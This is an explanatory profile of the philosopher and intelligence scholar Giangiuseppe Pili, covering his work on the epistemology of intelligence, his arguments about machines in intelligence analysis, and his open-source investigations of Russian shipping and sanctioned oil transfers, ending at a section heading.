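# Giangiuseppe Pili: from Italian philosophy to intelligence studies

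## How did Pili move from philosophy to intelligence studies?

Giangiuseppe Pili is an Italian philosopher who became a scholar of intelligence, the information work behind security decisions. Since 2023 he has been an assistant professor in the Intelligence Analysis Program at James Madison University in Virginia.

In intelligence studies, "intelligence" means information that people gather, assess and deliver to help a decision-maker act against a rival or a threat. Suppose a defence minister wants to know whether a hostile fleet is about to sail. Somebody has to collect material, such as intercepted radio messages, reports from an agent in the port and photographs of the quays. Somebody then has to decide how far to trust each item and combine them into a judgment the minister can use. This second step is intelligence analysis, the subject Pili teaches.

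Some of the material can be public. Anyone can buy satellite images, follow ships through the signals they broadcast, or read what sailors post on social media. Intelligence that analysts produce from such material is called open-source intelligence, or OSINT. James Madison University's *Beyond the classroom* (2025) describes how students in Pili's own programme combine satellite data, campaign modelling and OSINT tools to map international behaviour and forecast what may come next. Intelligence studies is the academic field that examines all of this, including the history of the agencies and their methods, ethics and theory.

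Pili started in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is and when a person has good grounds for a belief. The analyst with the fleet problem faces the same questions in her work. Her evidence is incomplete, and some of it may come from an opponent who wants to mislead her. If she tells the minister that the fleet will sail and it does, it may still be unclear whether she knew or guessed well.

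### Siena and Milan

In his essay *Sulla Pedagogia* ("On Pedagogy"), Pili describes a long dissatisfaction with his state education in Italy, with the possible exception of the University of Siena. It began around his last three years of secondary school, when he started to think about how he would prefer to study. After Siena, he went to Università Vita-Salute San Raffaele, a private university in Milan, for his master's degree and his doctorate, which he finished on time in 2017.

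Sources describe Pili's doctorate differently. The current version of his James Madison University staff profile gives "Philosophy and Sciences of the Mind", and Pili uses the same words in Italian in his author's note, so this is probably the formal name. *Dr Giangiuseppe Pili*, the biography on the website of RUSI, the London defence think tank where he later worked, calls it a PhD in "analytic philosophy". In the essay on teaching, Pili himself writes "epistemology and political philosophy". The last two seem to describe what he worked on, not a different degree.

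Pili still counts himself, with reservations, as part of analytic philosophy, a tradition that works through logic, definition and close argument. In a piece on teaching logic to children, he recalls studying formal logic and set theory for many years "alongside everything else", as a foundation that rarely showed on the surface of his work. He says he has applied logical thinking to subjects "from war to society", but admits that he never fell in love with the symbols and cares more about meaning and ordinary language. His early writing fits that description well and contains a great many definitions.

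Pili's doctoral thesis was *Individui, conoscenza e società: un'epistemologia delle virtù per i modelli di democrazia*, or "Individuals, knowledge and society: a virtue epistemology for models of democracy". Virtue epistemologists ask whether a person reached a belief through an intellectual virtue, such as a good memory, careful reasoning or fairness towards evidence she dislikes, whereas much of epistemology focuses on whether the evidence supports the belief. On a common version of the view, a person knows something when she gets it right because of such a virtue. Someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it shows the correct time has a true belief, but only by luck, so he does not know the time.

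Virtue epistemologists disagree about what a virtue is. Ernest Sosa means dependable abilities like eyesight, while Linda Zagzebski means character traits like open-mindedness. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, members of the school tend to agree that epistemology is normative, meaning that it concerns what people ought to believe. They reject the American philosopher W. V. Quine's suggestion that philosophers drop such questions and study only the psychology of how people think, though they are generally happy to use empirical findings.

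The approach applies to groups as well as individuals. A court can have the habit of hearing both sides, for example, or a newspaper of checking its stories. Pili's thesis dealt with both individuals and groups, since James Madison University describes it as a work on "individual and social analytic epistemology". RUSI describes it as logic and the theory of knowledge "applied to political institutions".

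He claimed that democracy is the best form of government on grounds of knowledge, whereas the more familiar defence is moral and holds that people have a right to a share in decisions that bind them. Prijić-Samaržija, in *The Epistemology of Democracy*, calls the general project an inquiry into the "epistemic justification" of democracy as a system of procedures, institutions and practices, and says that it necessarily brings epistemologists and political philosophers together. Defending democracy this way requires showing that its institutions are good at finding out what is true and which policies work.

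An obvious objection is that most voters know little about most policies, so a government of experts ought to do better by this standard. The usual reply is that elections and a free press expose mistakes, and that experts who face no opposition have trouble discovering their own. Judging by his title, Pili's contribution was to frame this argument in terms of virtues, asking what citizens and institutions have to be like for democracy to deserve the praise.

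### A book on war

Pili began working on security before he finished his doctoral thesis. In 2015, two years before he received his doctorate, the Rome publisher Aracne published his *Filosofia pura della guerra* ("Pure Philosophy of War"), and he joined the Italian Society of Military History. He was therefore working on conflict and the philosophy of knowledge at more or less the same time.

Pili wanted a "pure" philosophy of war, one that owed nothing to morals or even to political philosophy. Most philosophers who write about war work in the just war tradition and ask when a state may go to war and how it may fight. Pili explained his aim in the introduction to an interview with the English philosopher Alexander Moseley, where he also said his interest in the topic had begun almost ten years earlier, which suggests the early 2010s. Moseley's *A Philosophy of War* had inspired him. He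 wrote a long article about it and later invited Moseley to contribute a chapter on the causes of war to a collective volume. But he also criticized Moseley, writing that he tries to keep moral judgment out of his account but in fact defends a picture of human beings as free to choose, and bases a radical pacifism on it.

Bellusci's (2016) review of the book, *Definire la guerra*, gives the clearest account of what Pili put in its place. The starting point is Carl von Clausewitz's definition of war as the politics of a state continued by other means. Bellusci objects that this leaves the status of terrorism, psychological warfare and other irregular violence unclear, since they are hard to recognise as either politics or war proper. Moseley's alternative, organised conflict of limited duration between social groups, allows for participants other than states, but it also includes riots and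 revolutions.

Pili himself defines war as a relation between two parties, each capable of hostile intentions, in which at least one uses force to make the other follow its intentions. Peace is the absence of this relation. The parties may be persons, groups of persons or states, so the phrase "war on terror" makes sense even if the other side is not a state.

Bellusci praises the definition as "sufficiently vague and flexible" because a reader can apply it broadly or narrowly. But it seems open to the same objection as Moseley's. If single persons can be parties, then a mugging seems to qualify, since one person uses force on another to make him hand over his wallet. Pili was aware that vagueness is a problem in this area. In the preview of a paper on the subject, he applied the ancient sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap, to war. One gunshot is not a war, and neither are two, so at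 what point do a million gunshots become a war? He concluded that theories of war are full of such puzzles and that only an ontology of war, a philosophical account of what kind of thing a war is, could solve some of them.

Bellusci also sets out the book's argument that war is not necessary. Neither human nature nor society makes it inevitable. Many wars that could have happened did not, and fighting consumes so much that nobody can keep it up for long. War is not logically necessary either. It grows out of conflicting interests, incompatible views of the world, or disagreement about how to reach a shared goal, but one can conceive without contradiction of a situation in which interests and world views converge or don't touch, and so pose no danger of war. But war becomes more likely when disputes multiply, when they concern permanent needs such as energy or access to computer systems, when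 a movement like the nationalism of 1914 takes hold, and when parts of a society feel so marginal that violence seems the only way to press their interests.

### From war to knowledge

The book points towards intelligence in its discussion of weapons. Bellusci cites the Chinese strategists Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui, who argued in 1999 that weapons had spread far beyond the military sphere, to sanctions, hacking and media manipulation. If they are right, a weapon cannot be defined just as an object that kills or injures. The broader definition in Bellusci's account is any causal chain that an agent plans and deliberately uses to constrain an enemy's will or capacity to act. A forged document that persuades a general to hold back his reserves would meet this definition, as would a shell.

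This led Pili to the category of "epistemic war" (*guerra epistemica*), meaning any war whose intrinsic aim is to control some region of space, in a global setting, through knowledge and for the sake of knowledge. Bellusci presents it as a concept for the borderless conflicts of a globalised world. In 2015 Pili also applied it to the Cold War, which he described as a fight between two sides over each other's knowledge and information.

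The Cold War is probably the better illustration. The superpowers avoided fighting each other directly and put enormous effort into learning each other's secrets and protecting their own. Pili's definition counts that effort as the war itself, whereas a historian of battles would treat it as support work. Intelligence agencies carry it out, so a philosopher who holds this view and specialises in the theory of knowledge has a clear reason to study them next.

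### Calabria and Dublin

Pili's first post in the field dates from 2017, the year of his doctorate. An older version of his James Madison University staff profile lists him as a research fellow from that year at the Intelligence Lab of the University of Calabria, in Rende in southern Italy, and at the Italian Society of Intelligence. The 2017 date can only apply to the laboratory, because the society took up research on intelligence from 2018, according to the preface to Pili and Kolodii's *Intelligence & Interviews*. Its author, Mario Caligiuri, the professor who has supported Pili's projects at Calabria, dates the university's own research on intelligence back to 1999. RUSI and the NATO Defence College's *Giangiuseppe Pili* both call Pili an "external member" of the laboratory, which suggests a looser tie than "research fellow" does.

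Caligiuri also names Pili as a teacher on Calabria's master's course in intelligence but does not say when he started. The society's stated aim was to have the study of intelligence recognised in Italian schools and universities. Pili was therefore joining a discipline that was not yet well established in Italy, and his doctorate in philosophy may have been less of a handicap than it would have been in an established department.

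His next post was at Dublin City University in Ireland, where the older James Madison profile lists him as an assistant professor in 2018–2019. In the current profile, James Madison writes only that he "lectured" in intelligence analysis there, on the International Master in Security, Intelligence and Strategic Studies, and RUSI calls him a former lecturer in intelligence studies. These descriptions are compatible, since assistant professors give lectures. In the essay on teaching, Pili writes that during these years he joined European higher education and taught epistemology, research methods and several other courses. The older profile lists no other new post until RUSI in 2021, although the Calabrian connection continued throughout.

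While he was changing countries, Pili published the article that joins his two fields most directly, *Epistemology and Intelligence* (Pili, 2018). He writes that "we need an epistemology of intelligence." As a preliminary step, he aims to lay the foundations for a theory, rather than build one, by collecting the unsolved problems and stating each as a philosophical puzzle, as epistemologists do with knowledge in general. He published a definition of intelligence in 2019.

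That sentence is the nearest he comes to stating a reason for the move, though it explains a research programme more than a change of career. He and his co-editor Roman Kolodii give another reason in *Intelligence & Interviews*, a 2024 collection of conversations with specialists. They write that they started the series from a shared idea that intelligence and security are fundamental to open and transparent public debate in societies with liberal political values. That idea seems closely related to his thesis on knowledge and democracy, but it explains a project he began in 2020, when he had already been in the field for three years.

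The rest is inferred from the order of events. Pili's thesis was about how political institutions acquire knowledge, his book on war had led him to wars over knowledge, and his first post after both was in an intelligence laboratory. These ideas connect, and he may have planned the move from the start. He may also have simply taken the job that best suited him after his doctorate.

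## What has he argued about intelligence and the machines that might do it?

After calling for an epistemology of intelligence in 2018, Pili turned to the question of what intelligence is, which already had many answers. He traces the modern debate to Michael Warner, a CIA historian who published "Wanted: A Definition of Intelligence" in 2002.

In *Toward a Philosophical Definition of Intelligence*, Pili (2019) uses a common method in analytic philosophy. He collects intuitions about intelligence from the literature, discusses them, looks for a rational justification and then defends a general definition. The existing definitions disagree on basic points. The Italian government's glossary has two entries, one for a product made from news that matters to national security and another for the activities and organisations that make it. Milton Diaz, whom Pili also cites, defines intelligence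 as any process that produces knowledge for making a decision, which would seem to include reading restaurant reviews before booking a table. Pili also asks whether the word refers primarily to an object or to a property, and leaves that question open.

Two years later he described the intelligence process as a "social epistemic activity" that people pursue to give a human customer a particular "informational artifact". When a minister wants to know whether a hostile fleet will sail, for example, finding out is social because the radio operator, the agent in the port and the analyst each do part of the work, and epistemic because they seek knowledge. The minister is the customer, and the written assessment is the artifact. A box of quay photographs that nobody evaluates does not fit this description, which seems right.

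But a marine weather forecast for the same minister does qualify. Meteorologists pool their measurements and give him a document about tomorrow's sea. Few people would call that intelligence, because there is no opponent involved.

### Why intelligence depends on politics

Pili argues that intelligence work requires political values. By "political" he means only a judgment about who the opponent or enemy is. This judgment is normative, and "there is no such thing as 'an enemy' in nature". A satellite image can show a destroyer's length and number of missile tubes, but whether the ship is threatening or reassuring depends on which government is judging it.

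He calls intelligence "politically laden" both internally, because policy depends on human needs, values and goals, and externally, because an opponent fights back. For example, an admiral who suspects that a satellite is overhead can move his ships or send false radio messages. Particles don't deliberately evade or deceive the physicists who study them, and Pili concludes that physics is more difficult than intelligence but less complex. He argued earlier that intelligence is political in *Intelligence and Social Epistemology* (2019). He distinguishes this political character from "politicization", the harmful practice of distorting findings to suit a policy.

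This is persuasive about where the label "enemy" comes from. It is less clear that humans have to carry out every step of a task just because their values define it. Once a government has decided which country is its rival, whether that country's fleet has loaded ammunition is a factual question, and somebody with no view on the rivalry could answer it.

### Gaspard's objection and the special issue

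Jules Gaspard, now a senior lecturer at Deakin University in Australia, had already challenged the search for a definition in "Intelligence without Essence: Rejecting the Classical Theory of Definition" (2017). On the classical theory, a definition gives conditions that every instance meets and nothing else does, as "unmarried man" does for "bachelor". An alternative is the cluster concept, which covers things that have enough features from a list, even if no one feature belongs to them all (see Swartz 1997). Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was games. If intelligence is like this, then a report to a minister, an act of sabotage by a spy agency and an oil company's file on a competitor might all count as intelligence without sharing an essence.

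Pili was closer to this view than his project suggests. In the 2019 article he thanks Gaspard for a discussion about defining intelligence, calls intelligence "a vague word", and quotes Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, which contains the passage on games. He was more cautious still in *Deciphering intelligence analysis* (2022), where he writes that there is "no one unifying definition" of intelligence, adds that vagueness is not a mistake if it mirrors reality, and leaves the real definition of intelligence analysis for another paper. Despite Gaspard's objection, Pili's description of the process can still hold for the central cases, but it falls short of the general definition he set out to find.

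The two men then published a special issue of the journal *Intelligence and National Security* together in October 2022. *Integrating intelligence theory with philosophy* (Gaspard and Pili, 2022) explains that law, education and science each have their own branch of philosophy, but intelligence studies never developed one, so it rests on assumptions that nobody contests. Pili announced the issue on Scuola Filosofica, the philosophy website he founded, and hoped it would be the starting point for a new branch, "the philosophy of intelligence".

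Several contributions apply standard philosophical questions to the analyst's work. Kira Vrist Rønn argues that objectivity in intelligence covers more than one norm. Martha Whitesmith examines whether analysts should aim at justified true belief, the traditional account of knowledge as a true belief held for good reasons. That aim is difficult in the case of the fleet, because the analyst can improve her reasons today but will learn whether her belief is true only when the ships sail or stay. Mary Manjikian draws on feminist epistemology, which studies whose voices count when people produce knowledge. The issue also covers ethics, including how to reconcile collective security with individual rights and whether analysis has moral value even when it has no impact.

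The reception was mixed. *Special Forum on intelligence and theory* (De Werd, Coulthart and colleagues, 2024) set the philosophical project beside three other recent attempts to renew the field. The forum grew out of panels at a 2023 conference, and its editor, Peter de Werd, notes that some scholars and practitioners still doubt that the field needs new schools of thought. Hamilton Bean, who once worked for a private intelligence contractor, expects that an average American intelligence analyst would not recognise any contributor's name. Stephen Coulthart complains that interdisciplinary fields can revisit their key terms decade after decade and stagnate, which some scholars think has happened with "intelligence". This complaint bears directly on Pili's 2019 article. But Coulthart agrees with Gaspard and Pili that philosophers can help with ethical questions such as covert action and bulk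 data collection.

Hager Ben Jaffel and Sebastian Larsson disagree with Pili more deeply. They think intelligence studies has spent decades producing useful knowledge for the state, and that critical scholarship should be "useless" to practitioners. Yet their account of how politicians, police and border officials construct the threatening outsider resembles Pili's premise that enemies do not exist in nature. They conclude that scholars should study the people who apply the label, in police forces and prisons as well as secret services. Pili thinks intelligence needs the label before it can help a decision-maker.

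In their statement for the forum, Pili and Gaspard argue that historians' case studies, each tied to a time and place, do not necessarily answer general questions about intelligence. They count three waves of theory, beginning in the early 1990s, around 2005 and in recent years. They want scholars to strengthen the field's general theory, but they also want several schools to coexist, each with its own vocabulary.

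### Efficient smart machines

Pili's main work on AI is *Why HAL 9000 Is Not the Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2021). HAL, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, describes its series as "foolproof and incapable of error" and later kills most of the crew.

Pili is confident that intelligence analysis will survive, because governments and companies will still want it, but he is less sure about the analysts. In his account, the process exists to serve the customer, whoever or whatever carries it out. He admits that if a machine were as reliable and accurate as a human mind, the analyst would have little left to do. The case for keeping analysts therefore has to rest on what machines can't do.

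He avoids the term "artificial intelligence", which he considers vague and too exciting to the imagination, and writes instead about "efficient smart machines", or ESMs. An ESM performs a task efficiently within a limited domain, given a specific set of inputs and rigid rules. For Pili, it doesn't matter whether the machine is intelligent, and he quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who points out that the app on his phone need not be intelligent to beat him at chess. Pili adds that an ESM is deterministic, so its behaviour is "entirely fixed and predictable" from its rules and inputs.

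This suits a chess program or a missile-warning system, but it suits the language models of 2026 much less well. One model can translate an intercepted message, write software and summarise a hundred reports, so its domain is hard to define. Its developers can inspect every number inside it but usually cannot predict its answer without running it.

### Can a machine add anything new?

The article's central claim is that machines only draw out what their data already contain. Pili borrows Immanuel Kant's idea of analysis. "Bachelors are unmarried" is an analytic judgment because it spells out what the word already means, whereas "my neighbour is a bachelor" is synthetic because it adds information. According to Pili, machines use their own rules to infer conclusions from the available data, and these conclusions clarify what we know without adding to it. In *Deciphering intelligence analysis*,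 he argues that analysts, by contrast, spend their time putting together information about the world, so their goal is "synthesis, and not analysis", despite their job title. If he is right about both, machines cannot do the most important part of an analyst's job.

Pili gives the example of a database that lists Bach's music under Beethoven's name. A machine that relies on it will always attribute the music to Beethoven, so someone who knows music has to catch the error. He also uses the economist Ludwig von Mises's distinction between calculating probabilities for a class of events and understanding a unique one. An insurer may know how many sixty-year-olds die each year without knowing whether a particular one will. A minister usually wants to know about a particular case, such as whether this president will attack this neighbour. Pili grants that machines may calculate the odds better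 than people, but thinks only analysts can understand a new situation.

"Unfolding" probably doesn't describe what a language model does. A valid deduction from true premises cannot produce a falsehood, but language models often produce falsehoods, even about subjects on which their training data are mostly accurate, because they generalise from examples to new cases. This kind of inference is risky, and it is much closer to what an analyst does with scattered reports than to analysis in Kant's sense.

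Even pure deduction can teach people a great deal. Every theorem follows from axioms and is therefore "trivial" in Pili's sense, but AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. Likewise, an intelligence agency may hold all the pieces of an answer in separate files that no one has connected, and the minister would learn something new if a machine connected them.

The argument from unique events has a different weakness. Pili relies on William Odom, a former director of the US National Security Agency, who wrote that nobody can predict an adversary's exercise of free will. If so, human analysts can't predict it either. They may still understand a foreign leader better than a machine does, but Odom's point doesn't show this.

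Some of Pili's other claims are now out of date. He wrote that ESMs were "far from mastering languages in an active sense" and could handle only the mechanical features of language that do not require a grasp of meaning. ChatGPT appeared about a year and a half later. Philosophers can still argue about whether language models grasp meanings, but the models converse, translate and draft reports fluently, which will matter to an agency deciding whom to hire. He also stressed that AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, needed thousands of games to correct a mistake. A language model can often adapt to a new task after a few examples in the user's message.

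### Who checks the machine?

Another of Pili's arguments has held up better. Even if ESMs could perform every task in intelligence analysis, including the final synthesis, he argues, somebody would still have to check that the results were accurate and the method reliable. If a second machine did this, a third would have to check the second, and so on endlessly. So people must either trust some machine blindly, which he rules out for any serious standard of intelligence, or do the checking themselves.

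Mathematics now has a good way to stop this regress. An AI system writes a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. Mathematicians need to trust the checker, whose core is small enough for experts to examine, and to make sure that the theorem it checked is the one they meant, but they don't need to trust the system that wrote the proof. A human still makes the final check, as Pili wanted, with much less work.

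A judgment about an adversary's intentions has no such checker. The admiral may not have decided yet whether to sail, and he may have planted some of the evidence. Waiting for the outcome does not always help, because if the minister believes the warning and puts his own navy on alert, the admiral may stay in port, and nobody will know whether the warning was wrong or whether it worked.

But the regress applies to people as well. If an unchecked machine deserves no trust, it is hard to see why an unchecked analyst should, and Pili doesn't explain why the chain of checks may stop with her. His Bach example suggests a better answer, that a check's value depends on its independence. He says the expert in that example must have access to different materials and rules of inference from the machine's. On this view, a human who only reads and approves the machine's summary adds very little, while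 a second system with separate sources might add something.

Pili's historical case fits this reading. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a technical error and did not report an attack, which may have prevented a Soviet retaliation. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, a judgment based on knowledge of war and governments rather than on satellite data.

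Petrov's case alone cannot show that people are generally the safer judges. In 1941, for example, Stalin dismissed accurate warnings of a German invasion. Pili's own worry is narrower and, I think, more convincing. He asks whether someone like Petrov would be on duty in a similar crisis today, and whether we would trust ourselves over the latest technology.

### Losing ground while remaining necessary

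Pili argues that intelligence will still need analysts, but he predicts that they will lose ground to machines anyway because of how institutions spend money.

Pili argues that a new machine is safer for a politician to fund than training for analysts. He compares the choice to one between a supergun and a universal definition of peace. The politician would choose the gun because engineers can improve it step by step and everyone can see the result. A missile also "cannot argue against its existence". Training analysts is much more like defining peace, because scholars disagree about the core skills and the benefits are hard to measure. Pili expects the damage from this preference to be hard to notice. Analysts may be unable to detect a fault in the software, technicians usually cannot judge the intelligence, and political bias is harder to spot when it comes from a system that people regard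 as accurate.

He offers no budget figures, so this remains an argument from analogy. But it doesn't depend on machines being bad at language or incapable of synthesis, and better machines would make the temptation stronger. The argument also sets him apart from Nick Hare and Peter Coghill, two former practitioners who expect the analyst to become a "curator" or "librarian" whose role will "fit around the machinery". Pili doesn't consider this view entirely sustainable, because someone has to judge whether the output is plausible. He still advises analysts to learn the new tools and help create them.

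After ChatGPT appeared, he returned to machine intelligence in *Defining Intelligence as a Cognitive Capacity*, a reply to a reader published on Scuola Filosofica. Here "intelligence" means mental ability. He proposes that something is intelligent if it solves a given problem through a causal capacity and not by chance, which recalls the virtue epistemology of his doctoral thesis. He writes that ChatGPT is "maybe intelligent" in some capacity, but he finds AlphaZero much more convincing. He would "salute" a machine with general intelligence but had not yet seen one. He does not revisit his claim about language. He recommends his article on the future of intelligence analysis as a "partial but good account" of part of the discussion.

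## What does he do as an open-source investigator and teacher?

In 2021, Pili joined RUSI in London as a research fellow in geospatial and imagery analysis, the work of drawing intelligence from images and location data. His work there included tracking North Korean ships, according to James Madison University's *Oil, obfuscation and the open sea* (2024).

In 2023 he became an assistant professor at James Madison University but stayed with RUSI as an associate fellow. The university lists the fellowship under RUSI's open-source group, while RUSI lists it under proliferation and nuclear policy. He is also a senior non-resident associate fellow at the NATO Defence College, the alliance's school in Rome for senior officers and officials. His author's note in The Maritime Executive's *Russia's "Syria Express" Convoys May Be Combining Multiple AIS Tricks* suggests that his titles had not changed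 by late May 2026.

### The voyages of the Sparta IV

Pili's best-documented investigation concerns the Sparta IV, a Russian cargo ship whose owner says it carries commercial goods. Less than a week after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Turkey announced that it would use the 1936 Montreux Convention to restrict military and auxiliary vessels in the Bosporus, the strait leading to the Black Sea. Civilian freighters could still pass. In *Ghost ship*, a paper for the NATO Defence College, Pili, Crawford and Loxton (2023) asked whether the Sparta IV was really moving military equipment. Jack Crawford worked at RUSI and Nick Loxton at Geollect, which supplied the tracking data. All three also wrote a shorter account, *Greyzone Lawfare*, published by RUSI.

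They started with the ship's signals. International rules require ships to carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS), which continuously broadcasts their position, speed and course to receivers on land and on satellites. From satellite images and records of these broadcasts, the team counted at least six voyages in 2023 between Tartus, the Russian naval base in Syria, and Novorossiysk, a Russian port on the Black Sea. The ship docked only at naval terminals at both ports, which is odd for a commercial freighter.

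In August, the ship's signals stopped for 292 hours, starting off the Greek island of Lemnos. Satellite images showed the ship at the base in Tartus during this gap, from at least 7 to 10 August. The team concluded that the crew was now using much longer silences to hide the ship's movements.

Next they worked out what the ship could carry. It is 122 metres long and has two cranes that can lift up to 55 tons, enough for a battle tank. In one satellite image of Tartus, they measured 17 vehicles at roughly 8 by 2.5 metres, close to the size of the KAMAZ-5350, a Russian military truck that is 7.85 metres long and 2.5 metres wide. They also compared volumes. The ship can take 44 refrigerated containers, which hold 1,183 cubic metres in total. A KAMAZ occupies about 64.6 cubic metres, so just over 18 trucks would take up the same space.

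These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because many civilian lorries are also about 8 metres by 2.5, and a space with the volume of 18 trucks doesn't necessarily have room to park 18 trucks. The team was careful to call the measurements "compatible" with the KAMAZ.

The date of the image also differs between sources. RUSI gives 26 February 2022, but the passage of *Ghost ship* quoted in Shephard Media's *Research paper points to a Russian 'ghost navy' providing logistical support* gives 26 February 2023. The later date is almost certainly right, because the ship left Tartus on 1 March 2023 and an image from February 2022 would predate Turkey's restrictions.

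Finally, the Sparta IV belongs to the group of Oboronlogistics, a Moscow company reportedly set up to handle logistics for the Russian defence ministry. Britain, the United States and others have sanctioned the company, whose website featured a video of the ship loading military cargo.

The team drew a firmer conclusion from this evidence for the NATO Defence College than for RUSI. They wrote of the ship's "likely use" for military transport in the RUSI version, but wrote in the other that open-source material "proves" it. In text quoted by Shephard Media, they called the ship's capacity and ownership "only pieces of circumstantial evidence" and cited the tracker positions and the images as proof.

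"Likely" seems the better word. Tracker data can prove where a ship was, but not what it carried. The images show what stood on the quay, but it can be hard to tell which way the goods were going. In early August, for example, the ship appeared to be "loading or unloading" dozens of military items in Tartus. If it was unloading, that equipment was going to Syria, not to the war in Ukraine. The images from Novorossiysk on 15 July are better evidence because they probably show military equipment coming off the ship in Russia, though they don't show where it went next.

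The legal question is harder still, because satellite images cannot establish whether a civilian ship with military cargo breaks the rules. It does so only if the cargo, or the ship's service to the defence ministry, makes it an auxiliary vessel under the convention. In the RUSI article, the team wrote that such voyages were "in breach of international law". By spring 2024 Pili was more cautious, writing with Armenzoni in *As Russia's "Syrian Express" Takes the Long Way Home, NATO is Watching* that the ships "may have breached" the convention.

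Other researchers support the main finding. *A Wolf in Ship's Clothing*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the same ship's trips between the same naval facilities back to at least September 2022 and concludes that Russia uses civilian vessels to move arms. This support is not fully independent, because CSIS also relied on AIS data and satellite images.

### When the ships respond

Pili's later articles on these ships give good examples of his point that opponents fight back. In spring 2024 the Sparta IV turned around before the Black Sea and took a weeks-long detour around Europe to Kaliningrad. In May the tanker General Skobelev apparently stopped transmitting in the Strait of Sicily, much further from Syria than such ships usually did. In *After Close Scrutiny, Russian "Ghost Fleet" Ships May Be Changing Tactics*, Pili and Armenzoni (2024) suggested that attention from independent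 trackers might have caused the change. That is possible, but ships in wartime have other reasons to hide. Pili himself later attributed these ships' naval escorts to the growing risk of drone strikes and sabotage.

By 2026 the deception had become more elaborate. Pili and two co-authors, the James Madison student Peter Boerstling and the maritime cybersecurity specialist Gary Kessler, wrote about a convoy that sailed from Russia to Tartus that spring. On 8 May a signal from the freighter Sparta (not the Sparta IV) put it in Kaliningrad, moving at 49.8 knots, faster than any ship of its size can go. Satellite images showed the convoy in the Mediterranean.

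The authors appear to place the ships near Malta on 10 May and in Tartus, about a thousand nautical miles away, on 11 May. These dates need some correction, and the Malta image is probably older. But the images show that the convoy reached Tartus, although it had declared Port Said in Egypt as its destination. The inquiry began with the question of what the ships were carrying, and the authors write that the "exact cargo is unknown".

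### Oil laundering

Pili also led a six-month investigation into how Russia sells oil despite sanctions, with Kessler and Alessio Armenzoni, an analyst at the Open Source Centre in London. The US Naval Institute published it in June 2024 as *Red Flags*. At the time, tankers with Western insurance could carry Russian crude only if the buyer had paid no more than $60 a barrel. Tanker operators hide where the oil came from and what it cost by transferring it between ships at sea, sometimes several times, and blending it on the way. The team identified four transfer areas: the Laconian Gulf in Greece, Hurd's Bank near Malta, the waters off Ceuta, and a new site off the Romanian port of Constanța.

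They turned their procedure into a general method called MARINE. An analyst looks for odd behaviour in the AIS records, such as two tankers sailing side by side or a ship that sits deeper in the water halfway through a voyage. She checks for false signals, identifies the ships, and looks into their owners and insurance. Then she compares oil prices and, if possible, confirms the transfer with satellite images. Finally, she classifies the ship as clean, apparently compliant but suspect, or clearly involved in suspicious activity.

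The price is the hardest part to establish. Pili, Armenzoni and Kessler (2024), in *Russia's Shadow Fleet Tactics Exposed*, point out that only brokers and traders know what a buyer paid. An analyst could therefore follow a barrel from port to refinery and still not know whether the sale was legal. The market price gives a general indication, and Russia's Urals crude had traded above the cap since July 2023.

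This makes the method's last step troubling. According to James Madison University, MARINE advises authorities to blacklist ships in both lower categories, including those that are merely suspect. "Once blacklisted, basically anything you do with the ship is illegal," Pili says. Yet in DFRLab's *Oil laundering at sea* (2024), he and his co-authors write that investigators must prove "beyond doubt" that a ship and its managers systematically break the law. A great deal therefore depends on the strictness of the safeguard, a third-party check that Pili, Armenzoni and Kessler place before the blacklisting in their conference slides, *Fighting Shadows and Ghosts*.

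The team is less reliable on costs. In the DFRLab article, they take a United Nations estimate of $42 million for a mid-sized tanker in 2006 and infer that buying and maintaining the fleet must cost "far into the hundreds of billions of dollars". They put the fleet at 400 to 1,200 ships or more. Even 1,200 tankers at that price would cost about $50 billion, and these are old ships. Maintenance and larger tankers would raise the total, but the team doesn't show that they would raise it to hundreds of billions.

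In the slides, Pili also calls AI a "force multiplier" that is not enough to replace an analyst in this kind of work, much as he argued in 2021. The team proposed an anomaly-detection formula, COSMOS, for existing ship-monitoring software, but meant it to complement the human method.

### What open sources can do for NATO

While he was a research fellow at RUSI, Pili commented on open-source intelligence in Wired's *Their Photos Were Posted Online. Then They Were Bombed*. He noted that armed forces and intelligence services had used it for years. "The big change is the data fusion capability of open source intelligence now," he said, meaning that analysts can combine different sources into one realistic picture. He added that they also work faster. The August gap in the Sparta IV's signals is an example of fusion, because images supplied what the tracker lacked. But fusion doesn't help with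 a question that none of the sources can answer, such as what is inside a closed hold.

In *NATO's Evolving Landscape in Open Source Intelligence* (RUSI Journal, volume 170), Minniti and Pili examine NATO's doctrine on OSINT, Allied Joint Publication-2.9, and the role of open sources in its joint intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance process, through which commanders direct collection and receive the results. They think OSINT has advantages for collection and that NATO's members increasingly recognise this. But they discuss the challenges of the information environment and argue that NATO needs to develop further to keep its "intelligence dominance" on a more digital battlefield.

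Deception is one of these challenges. In *OSINT in NATO's Multinational Corps Northeast*, Spoor found that staff at one NATO headquarters knew an opponent could plant disinformation in open sources to steer their decisions, but that their working conditions were poorly suited to preventing it. The false AIS signals of 2026 are a simple example of such deception. Volume is another challenge. In January 2026 a NATO agency asked companies about systems that could collect and process open-source material at scale (DSEI Gateway News, *NATO issues RFI for OSINT processing capabilities*, 2026).

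Scholars disagree about how much OSINT has changed intelligence. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi call it an evolution of traditional practice that is "neither revolutionizing nor democratizing intelligence". Pili's comment to Wired is compatible with the view that OSINT is not revolutionizing intelligence. He is more optimistic than they are about democratization, since one of his principles is that nobody needs a security clearance to do real intelligence work.

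His own cases only partly support him. The oil team used European Space Agency satellite images and other data that anyone can get. A student with a laptop would struggle to repeat the Sparta IV team's work, which relied on Geollect's tracking data and on images from commercial satellite companies, one of which pointed a high-resolution satellite at the ship.

In the DFRLab article, Pili and his co-authors write that secret and open-source intelligence are each weaker when used alone. Secret services have the leverage of the state, while open investigators can inform the public and give banks and due-diligence firms findings they can use. He would like secret services and open investigators to share information through permanent channels.

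### Teaching with partial information

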